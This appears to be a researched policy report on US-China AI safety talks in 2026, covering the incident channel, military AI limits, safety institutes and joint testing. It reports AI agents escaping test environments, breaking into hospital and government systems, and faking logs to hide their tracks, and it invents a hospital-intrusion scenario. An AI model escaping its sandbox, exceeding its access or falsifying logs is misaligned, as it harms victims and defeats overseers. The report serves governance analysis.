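Bessent described the dialogue's purpose in terms of a specific danger, while Guo talked about AI serving the progress of civilization. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found a similar difference between the two governments' accounts of the whole summit. Washington publicized deals while Beijing publicized a doctrine, and they meant different things by the stability both claimed to have achieved. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists considered the promise of the new channels uncertain.

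According to Asia Times (2026), some Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted AI on the agenda for September because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after 28 other countries joined WAICO, Beijing's project, in July. But Trump and Xi had agreed to the dialogue two months before those countries signed. WAICO may have made the White House keener to go ahead, though a more likely motive is the alarm among American officials in April over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos.

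The two governments assigned the AI talks to their trade negotiators. On September 20, Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York for economic talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in one sentence at the end. China's commerce ministry called it the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent had concentrated on creating the incident channel.

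### The texts of September 2026

Late on September 25, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced the SI Dialogue and the incident channel. Beijing published its own list of results the next day. The table compares *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) with the American fact sheet, as quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026).

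| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment of" it |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

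The White House also announced that the two presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but China's list does not include this agreement. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, and the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The ministry did not adopt the term itself.

The White House uses "super intelligence" for what everyone else calls AI, so the difference in terms is harmless for most purposes. It could matter in a dispute over a particular incident, because superintelligence ordinarily means a system far more capable than people. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that the system involved was too simple to count. The governments could prevent this by listing the kinds of event they mean.

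The texts also differ slightly on timing, since China's uses "in", which fixes the month, while the American one uses "by", which would also have allowed an earlier meeting. The word "next" in both texts suggests that the governments counted the New York talks as the first exchange, though some reports called the November round the first.

More importantly, neither text defines an incident, gives a date for opening the channel or assigns the channel to an agency. Both commit the two governments to exchange views, which does not meet Keohane's definition of cooperation because a government can do so without adjusting any policy.

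### Shenzhen and the November round

On October 8 a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the reporter to the responsible Chinese authority without naming it, according to the financial news site 华尔街见闻. Vice Premier He, Bessent and Greer spoke by video on November 6. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) reports China's "serious concern" about recent American economic restrictions and does not mention AI.

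Bessent gave more detail in a speech on November 10, saying the governments expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He also described a direct channel through which either side could promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. If officials did compare how they test unreleased models, the talks would include work that the AI safety institutes do, as well as crisis communication.

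Trump and Xi met on November 19 in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific summit. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times (2026). At a press conference the next day, Trump said the two countries could work together on safeguards. They also agreed to write an action plan for their relationship as a whole.

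It is unconfirmed whether the November round took place as a separate meeting of officials. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported that the two sides were preparing it through the trade mechanism and had set it for November 27, a date for which the site named no source. The promised exchange may instead have been the presidents' conversation, since The Korea Times had interpreted the September fact sheet as referring to their meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the governments kept their promise, but a meeting of specialists would matter much more, because a few remarks between presidents cannot settle how an incident channel should work.

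### Bessent's account of a military agreement

After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on a limit to military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him giving two versions of that limit. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

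The two versions would allow different weapons. A drone that chooses its own target during a battle makes a military decision but does not launch a major operation, so it would break a rule covering all military decisions but not one covering only the launch of major operations.

No written statement from the meeting mentions the agreement, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Xi's general call for human control is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm it. On the same day in Shenzhen, the Chinese, Russian and American leaders declared in writing that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). So the governments could put a military principle in writing when they wanted to. The limit on military AI is weaker than the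 2024 nuclear statement because, for now, it rests on one official's remarks.

Even a written rule would leave open what counts as human involvement. An officer with ten seconds to approve a strike, for example, is involved in the decision but may not control it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than an opponent. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the AI's recommendations.

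### How an incident channel would have to work

Suppose a company in California is testing an AI agent that looks for flaws in software. Without being told to, the agent gets out of its test environment at 11 p.m. on a Monday in January and breaks into a hospital network in Chengdu, China, where it is 3 p.m. on Tuesday. The hospital loses its prescription and laboratory systems and starts sending ambulances elsewhere.

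Parts of this invented case have happened. According to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the break-in at Hugging Face happened during a safety exercise and involved nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models, which faked log entries to try to cover their tracks. In a later case, according to Australia, one of OpenAI's agents broke into a portal that holds the government's health data.

#### Getting the news to Washington

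Washington can warn Beijing about an AI accident only if it knows the accident happened. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents.

The United States has no such federal duty. California's frontier AI law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Even 24 hours is too long for the patients in Chengdu, and a state emergency office has no direct channel to Beijing. The October 2026 federal guidance on AI agents is voluntary, so in this case Washington might depend on the company to report the escape. Chinese authorities have more power to demand information from their developers, but that does not help if the developer has not noticed the escape.

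#### Deciding whether it counts

The two governments then need a threshold for notification. Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country could be one trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

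Suppose American developers find 200 cases a year in which an agent has entered a Chinese system without permission, and four of them do serious harm. If every unauthorized entry must be reported, Beijing gets an early warning about the hospital, but it also gets about four notices a week, 98 percent of them about nothing serious, and officials may stop reading them carefully. If only serious harm must be reported, Beijing gets four notices a year, each after the damage has begun. A compromise would be to send an urgent notice whenever an agent enters a hospital, power grid, bank or military network, and a monthly list of the rest.

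Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The September texts do not make clear whether the channel covers both. A threshold written for runaway agents might not cover a criminal gang's use of an American model to attack the same hospital, although misuse by non-state actors was the danger Bessent emphasized in May.

#### Someone to answer

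The channel between Washington and Beijing needs an office staffed at all hours, because an emergency such as a hospital's systems failing could happen at 2 a.m. Washington time. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that public statements do not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trade negotiators created the channel, but a trade office is unlikely to have someone on duty overnight who understands AI agents.

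Technical staff have to recognize the agent's activity, find out which other systems it has reached, and tell the hospital how to block it. If the agent falsifies logs, as the agents in the Hugging Face case did, the staff cannot rely on the logs alone. Triolo thinks such staff could work through existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. But the existing American institution, CAISI, is a small testing center without a permanent leader, and its Chinese counterpart, CnAISDA, cannot commit the Chinese state to anything.

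#### Accident or attack

If investigators in Chengdu traced an intrusion at a hospital to computers in the United States, Washington could tell Beijing that it was an accident. That assurance alone would not convince Beijing, because the US government might say the same thing after a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a hotline would be a step in the right direction, but that it was unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

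Help that Beijing can check would be more persuasive. The company could shut down the agent while Chinese investigators watched its traffic stop. It could also supply the network addresses the agent had used, the accounts it had taken over and the software flaw it had exploited to get in. A real attacker would be reluctant to reveal all this.

But American intelligence agencies may want to exploit the software flaw themselves, and thousands of American hospitals may not yet have repaired it. Telling Beijing about it could therefore help Chinese hackers as well as Chinese doctors. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. They could agree in advance that a notice will include what the victim needs to stop the damage but leave out the model's parameters, its training methods and the company's test results. They have announced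 no such rule, and it would not fully solve the problem of the software flaw.

#### Waking the presidents

Most incidents should stay with technicians, because involving political leaders makes an accident harder to handle quietly. Sisson thinks both leaders should hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. An incident that disables one hospital probably falls below that level, but it might reach it if the same agent moved into a military hospital or a regional power grid. The governments have published no rule for deciding when to inform the leaders.

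The two governments also have not said what would happen after an alert. China could ask for an inspection of the company, compensation for the hospital, or a ban on similar tests, and Washington would have no agreed procedure for answering.

A further problem would arise if the same accident happened in the other direction, with someone in a third country using a downloaded Chinese open-weight model to build an agent that disabled a hospital in Ohio. Bessent spoke of each side giving warnings about its own models, but the Chinese developer cannot see what people do with downloaded copies, and Beijing might learn of the incident from the American news. The two governments would have to decide whether such a model still counts as China's, and whether Beijing owes technical help when it could not have given a warning.

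American and Chinese officers already have a more developed system for encounters between ships and aircraft. They review their written rules of behavior every year and held two meetings under their maritime agreement in 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A separate working group on crisis communication met in Washington on November 2 and 3. AI officials could also hold regular reviews, but ships are easier to identify than software agents, and a navy knows immediately when one of its ships has been in a collision.

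### What specialists expect

The specialists who have commented on the talks do not expect a large agreement. Chan considers an arms control treaty or a grand bargain on AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November, and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would be satisfied for now with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

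They differ more over what a modest start can lead to. Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful even when tensions are high, and Sisson believes a small agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Chan also notes that Trump's confidence in America's lead gives him more room to approve talks. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, is more pessimistic. He thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up. He still sees some value in talks that help both governments understand the risks and build confidence.

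McGuire's argument is stronger against limits on AI than against accident warnings. A government that hopes to catch up will not agree to slow its developers, but it loses little by telling a rival that an AI agent has escaped. Still, the record supports his caution. Three years of contacts since 2023 have produced only one written rule on AI (the 2024 nuclear statement), and neither government is known to have used a channel. Triolo's and Sisson's hopes depend on details that the governments had not made public.

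### Pressure from chips and competition

On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule that further restricts China's access to advanced AI chips. It also covers data centers outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Treasury, which Bessent leads, is therefore asking China to cooperate on AI risk and also helped write the new chip limits.

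The rule did not stop the presidents from meeting or discussing AI. Beijing had also complained about American restrictions while taking part in the Geneva talks in 2024. But the chip limits could make the channel's work harder if a shortage of computing power already holds back safety training in Chinese laboratories, as some industry observers believe.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had recommended in May that the governments discuss chips in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere for AI talks. They instead put the AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, whose leaders, He Lifeng and Scott Bessent, also negotiate over tariffs and export restrictions. One advantage is that the two men speak often and have direct access to their presidents. Another is that the Treasury has a leading role in Executive Order 14409's review of frontier models. But a trade dispute could end the AI talks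 too. In September the governments extended their trade truce by two months, from November 10 to January 2027.

Trump's position allows for warnings but little shared work. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi instead spoke of a responsibility to manage AI and keep it under human control. VOA reports that Trump has made clear he does not want to share America's technological lead. In November he said that "whoever wins SI wins", while Bessent argued that an American lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using.

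An incident notice is compatible with this view of AI as a race, provided that the governments agree on how to handle software flaws. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent promised is harder to reconcile with it, because useful advice on testing a model for dangerous hacking skills would show Beijing what American testers can detect and perhaps what they miss. American officials may therefore offer only general guidance, much of which China could read in published documents.

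Trump also told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He does not seem to have thought this conflicted with joint safeguards with China. But his opposition means that any agreement with Beijing would probably be bilateral, at least while he is president.

### Two powers and everyone else

Beijing presents the bilateral talks as part of global AI governance. After the September summit, Guo called them an "important pathway" for it and repeated that the UN should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The September texts give the UN, WAICO and the network of AI safety institutes no role in the dialogue or the channel.

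The arrangement does not really replace what the United States gave up in 2025, since China never belonged to the network of institutes that Washington had led. A working incident channel would give the two main producers of frontier AI a way to warn each other, which they lacked even under Biden, before the American retreat. It would change little for other governments.

The Australian case is a warning for those governments, because an American company's agent got into an Australian government portal and Australia has no part in the new channel. An agent that escapes in California or Hangzhou is as likely to reach Brazil or Kenya as the rival superpower. AI has no equivalent of the convention that states adopted in 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster, which requires a country that has a nuclear accident to notify other countries that could be affected.

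China gains status from the bilateral talks, particularly when Trump describes the two countries as the only leading players. That status is different from leading other governments, and the talks may weaken Beijing's claim to lead them. Many WAICO members joined to have a voice in rules that others had written without them, so they would have reason to complain if China settled the most serious questions privately with Washington.

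But a wider body could do little about frontier AI without American and Chinese consent, so there is a practical case for starting with those two governments. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963. That August, they and Britain signed a partial ban on nuclear tests, which more than a hundred other states later joined. The Cuban missile crisis had given both governments reason to want the hotline and the treaty, so one did not cause the other, but the sequence shows that a private line between rivals need not prevent wider agreements. Washington and Beijing could make their channel useful to other countries by promising to pass on a warning whenever an incident threatens a third country. This would require no new organization or shared technology, but neither government has publicly proposed it.

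## Contact between US and Chinese safety bodies and scientists

The US and China have agreed to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents, but a warning is useful only if specialists on both sides understand it the same way. Testers and scientists can prepare for that without waiting for their presidents to act, by agreeing on definitions, comparing methods and publishing joint assessments. Some have been doing so since 2019.

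### A testing office and a network

CAISI tests models, while CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad. If the two met, American engineers would be talking to people who could not explain how a Chinese model had performed in a test, unless CnAISDA's member institutes sent their own testers.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to evaluate models have little power and the officials with power lack that knowledge. CAISI has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, but it cannot block a release. China has no evaluator with clear authority. Generalist diplomats and White House staff ran the American side of the 2024 Geneva talks, and the Asia Society blames the gap for the talks not continuing past the Biden administration.

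Documented contact between CAISI and CnAISDA is harder to find than contact involving other governments or more senior officials. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues saw little American interest in dealing with CnAISDA. Other governments were more willing. Britain's institute had approached Chinese organizations, and Singapore had worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a CnAISDA member, on red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Shortly before the September 2026 talks, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, according to the news site Domino Theory.

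### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

CAISI can study Chinese AI without a Chinese partner by running open-weight models on its own machines. Its first published evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the Chinese models performed worse on nearly all of them and were far more vulnerable to hijacking and to attempts to bypass their safeguards. They also repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI", according to NIST.

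Later reports were more restrained. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while the tests DeepSeek chose had suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that are not public, so DeepSeek could not have trained on them. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to make sure it was running the model correctly. Scientists in both countries could accept that kind of check, whatever they think of Lutnick's language.

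In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. They published the results a week after the model's launch and before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network was small and had no active defenders, so the result shows a danger to weakly protected organizations more than to well-run ones.

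Politics has affected when such results appear. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. In June 2026, administration officials reportedly told the center to pause publication of its evaluations. The report on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, came out a month later, so the pause had at least one exception.

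These reports make CAISI a necessary but awkward partner for Beijing. CAISI knows more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than any other American office, and Chinese developers could use its findings. But a Chinese tester who explained a weakness to CAISI would have to assume that CAISI might publish it in its next report on adversary AI.

### Whether the institutes' network should admit China

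Governments were building a network of AI safety institutes in 2024, but China's role in its meetings and joint tests remained uncertain, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*. CnAISDA's launch gave the network a possible Chinese member. In Paris, CnAISDA presented a document calling for safety institutes worldwide to share best practices and for early warning thresholds for AI systems that could cause catastrophes.

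The main reason to admit China is that its companies build models that people use everywhere. Werbach argues that assessments will eventually have to work across borders because AI platforms do. Chinese testers are also well placed to check whether safeguards against misuse vary by language. They may, because censorship can: in another evaluation, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. China also has suitable people, since even before CnAISDA existed, IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* had identified government-linked Chinese institutions doing work similar to that of the American and British institutes.

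However, CnAISDA cannot promise that a Chinese ministry or company will act on the network's agreements. Existing members might also speak less freely if CnAISDA joined, because they exchange evaluation methods, and a detailed method reveals what a government can detect. The most serious objection is that the United States might send fewer people or leave. If it left, the network would lose a body that examines unreleased models from five American developers, while gaining one with no known access to unreleased Chinese models.

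Observer status would reduce these risks. CnAISDA's testers could attend sessions on statistics, reporting and the reliability of benchmarks, but not those on hacking or weapons. Members could end the arrangement if it went badly. But Beijing has long complained about exclusive groups and might dislike a seat that barred it from some sessions.

Joint tests through a third country would avoid the question of membership. Singapore could run the same test once with a Chinese laboratory and once with the network, then publish both sets of results. It already has the necessary contacts on both sides. Britain has more testing experience, but Chinese institutions may doubt its neutrality because it assessed Kimi K3 with CAISI.

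Chinese testers don't need an invitation to use some of the same tools as their US counterparts. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro with Inspect, the British institute's openly available testing software, which Chinese testers can also download. If they reported their settings, outsiders could compare the two countries' results directly. Such comparisons and a Singapore-run test on an uncontroversial subject look more attainable for now than full membership.

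### Which safety research rivals can share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed treatment of what rivals can safely share. It begins with precedents, including one from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries wanted to avoid an accident, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

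Much AI safety research is harder to separate from what it protects against. Bucknall and colleagues ask whether each kind of work could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up with the leader, expose other national secrets, or give a hostile partner an opportunity for sabotage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The table gives their answers for four areas.

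| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Enables sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

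Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. It carries little risk of spreading capabilities, because the parties can limit it to facts they have agreed to reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries similarly let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified cameras of a fixed resolution. Secrets can still leak, because an inspector who counts chips in a data center also sees its locks and guards. A partner might also build a flaw into the verification system in order to cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws.

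Protocols are written procedures, such as a standard for protecting a model's weights from theft or a common definition of an AI incident. They mostly record what both sides already know, so they score lowest on every risk. Governments can still write them to favor their own industries, as they have done with other technical standards.

Infrastructure includes testing software and shared computer clusters. A cluster bought for safety research can also be used to train a more capable model, although partners who share the cluster are more likely to notice. Testing software such as Inspect carries much less risk.

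Sharing new evaluation techniques could improve a rival's models, because a good tester tries to get the best possible performance out of a model. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to think step by step greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers then built the technique into their products. Tests for hacking or weapons also draw on specialist knowledge that governments guard, so rivals could start with tests for false or biased content, which don't require such knowledge.

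Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the most suitable areas for cooperation. They rated the risks by expert judgment, without a formula, and did not study how much each kind of cooperation would help. Protocols are safe partly because they contain nothing new, so they may help less than verification, which would let one government check another's promises. But methods for measuring the use of computing power are at an early stage, and proofs that software meets its specification do not yet work for language models. Werbach identifies another obstacle, which no research design can remove: some dangerous uses of AI have military or intelligence value, and neither government is likely to give them up.

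### What official documents have in common

A companion study, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), looked for subjects on which the two countries already agree. It examined 44 documents in their original languages, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, standards, company white papers and technical reports on models. Researchers read them line by line and labeled 430 passages by the risk or governance method they discussed. Two authors then independently rated how far the countries agreed on each subject and resolved differences in their ratings by discussion.

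| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency for users, poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety, bringing different groups together |
| Moderate | Bias, weak cybersecurity, dangerous capabilities, opaque or fragile models | Evaluations, outside audits, registration, watermarks, adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, liability, limits on data and computing power |

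Agreement was strongest on subjects that hardly anyone opposes. It was weak on disclosure, on which an incident channel depends.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss how to test for capabilities that threaten national security and how to keep dangerous models away from non-state actors. They would leave the reliability of commercial products to standards bodies and newer ideas to unofficial dialogues. The governments' agenda in 2026 was similar to the one they recommend. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent emphasized non-state actors in May and testing in November, though there is no evidence that he took the idea from the study.

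The findings are less reliable for the Trump administration than for the Biden administration. The team collected the documents in April 2024, and 161 of the 189 American passages come from the executive branch, many of them from the Biden order that Trump later revoked. The team did not calculate how often its coders agreed, so another group might rate some subjects differently. Kimmel warns in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that the two governments may use the same words for different aims.

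### A common test for biological misuse

Biological misuse is a promising subject for a first joint test. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked former negotiators from official US-China dialogues and experts working on unofficial AI dialogues to rate twelve possible topics for official talks by value and feasibility. Biological safeguards ranked near the top for combined value and feasibility, but the former negotiators gave only nuclear risk and the repair of flaws in open-source software more than a 50 percent chance of progress. The Asia Society considers biological and nuclear dangers easier to discuss than hacking, because neither government wants third parties to acquire such weapons, while Washington accuses Beijing of cyber operations against American infrastructure.

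Suppose the two governments want to know whether a model would help an untrained person prepare a biological attack. The procedure and figures below are invented.

#### Agreeing on the question

American and Chinese documents have differed in how they treat the danger of AI helping someone make chemical or biological weapons. Biden's order addressed how much help a model adds beyond what someone could find on the internet. A safety benchmark from CAICT, the Chinese industry ministry's think tank, put hazardous chemicals under "content security", a broad category that also included gambling and pornography. A 2024 draft of a Chinese standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft removed them.

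Testing a model for forbidden content can give a different result from measuring how much help it adds. A model may fail a content test for repeating a fact from a public textbook, even though it has added nothing. A dangerous model may also pass the test if it corrects a beginner's laboratory mistakes without using any forbidden words. In this example, both teams agree to measure added help.

#### Testing the same model

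The teams publish a set of laboratory problems that require planning and troubleshooting but involve no dangerous organism. Each team recruits volunteers with no training in biology and randomly assigns half to use a search engine and half to use the search engine and a model with its safeguards off. Biologists judge the answers without knowing which group wrote them. The governments treat a 10-percentage-point improvement from using the model as the warning level.

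Both teams start with the same open-weight model. In the American trial, with 100 people in each group, 12 succeed without the model and 30 succeed with it. That is a gain of 18 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11, so the true gain could be as low as 7, which is below the warning level. The team repeats the trial with 400 people in each group and gets the same percentages, but the margin falls to about 5.5 points, which puts the result clearly above the warning level.

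The Chinese team also tests 400 people in each group but finds that success rises only from 12 to 18 percent, or 6 points. The teams' results differ by 12 points, and chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 7. Both teams use the same model, so they must be doing something differently. Perhaps the American volunteers received better advice on how to question it.

Here the teams face the problem Bucknall and colleagues describe. The American team could explain its advice in full, but that might also help a Chinese developer get more out of its models. It could say only that volunteers had an hour of training, but that might be too vague to be useful. Or Singapore could run both versions and report which part of the procedure caused the difference.

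#### Testing unreleased models

Once their results match, each team tests its own country's unreleased models at home. It adds questions about real dangers, which it keeps secret even from the other team. The two governments tell each other only whether each model gives below 10 points of added help, 10 to 20, or above 20.

| Item | American team | Chinese team |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, harmless problems and scoring guide | Publishes | Publishes |
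| Results for the shared open-weight model | Discloses in full | Discloses in full |
| Results for unreleased models | Discloses a band if the developer agrees | Discloses a band if the government agrees |
| Safeguards added after a high result | Describes in general terms | Describes in general terms |
| Secret questions and the models' answers | Withholds | Withholds |
| Techniques for getting the best answers | Withholds details | Withholds details |
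| Model weights and training methods | Withholds | Withholds |

The United States has already divided information this way. Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear dangers in a top-secret setting. It also helped Anthropic develop filters that detect dangerous nuclear questions. According to the Asia Society, other developers are learning the method behind the filters through an industry group, but the tests remain classified.

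A government could still lie about its unreleased models. If a Chinese developer later publishes the model's weights, the American team can repeat the test and compare the result with the band it received. The Chinese team usually cannot do the same, because most leading American models stay closed and the public versions have their safeguards on. Beijing would therefore accept a check that works better against its own companies. Secure computing environments might reduce this imbalance by letting an outsider run a test without seeing the model or revealing the questions. Bucknall and colleagues report early demonstrations of keeping the questions private, but both governments would have to trust the hardware.

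Even with this weakness, the exercise would give the two governments a common scale. If Chinese officials warned that a model had scored above 20, American officials would know what the score meant without receiving information that could help someone build a weapon.

### Scientists and former officials

Unofficial talks between outside experts, known as Track 2 dialogues, far outnumber official ones. Concordia AI, a safety organization in Beijing, counts twelve such dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to Kimmel.

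The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. The scientists first met at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023 and later met in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on red lines for AI systems, including copying themselves without human approval, helping to develop weapons and deceiving regulators. In Venice they proposed research on verification, and in Shanghai they addressed deception by AI systems.

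The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a more diplomatic dialogue since October 2019. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, an essay by Yaqi Li that was a runner-up in an annual contest, reports twelve rounds paid for by private foundations. In August 2024 the two institutions published a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side, and they updated it in January 2026. Negotiators can use it to see when the two sides mean different things by the same word, as they might with "incident" or "control".

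Concordia AI connects US and Chinese safety bodies and scientists. Its founder, Brian Tse, was once affiliated with an AI governance center in Oxford. The organization has written research with the Carnegie Endowment and organized the safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

Two wider projects also include scientists from both countries. The *Singapore Consensus*, which came out of a conference in April 2025, sets priorities for safety research and has 88 signatories from 11 countries. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio leads, reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in its interim edition in May 2024, along with the EU and the UN. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences advised on the report, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped write it.

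The report has already given people in both countries a common framework. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) uses the report's three categories (misuse, malfunction and wider effects on society) to propose an agenda for the official talks. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua center that runs the dialogue with Brookings, would start with cyber and biological misuse and create a joint technical group that meets regularly.

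### Whether research cooperation grew as policy cooperation collapsed

A China Focus essay makes the bold claim that research cooperation on AI governance intensified during the second Trump administration while policy cooperation broke down. It argues, plausibly, that climate diplomacy shrank when the presidents and envoys it depended on lost interest, but private foundations and universities could keep AI dialogues going without anyone's permission. It cites as examples the Singapore Consensus, the Shanghai meeting of the International Dialogues and a March 2026 workshop at Fudan University between the American-based Safe AI Forum and Chinese scholars.

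These examples show that cooperation continued, but not that it grew. Of the five International Dialogues listed in the essay, three took place in the fifteen months before Trump returned to office and two in a period of about the same length afterward. The number of meetings also does not measure how much participants shared in them.

Co-authorship would be a better measure, but the available figures end too early. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common home of American researchers' foreign co-authors and stayed first, though American safety researchers write most of their papers without any foreign co-author. The series leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, and it doesn't cover the Trump years that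 followed, so it can't show whether this established collaboration continued after the political break.

Xiao, however, wrote in September 2026 that opportunities for Chinese and American researchers to meet directly had become "increasingly limited". Xiao wants meetings in third countries or online so that participants do not have to worry about future travel or trouble for their employers. This is one person's testimony, but Xiao is an organizer of the longest-running dialogue.

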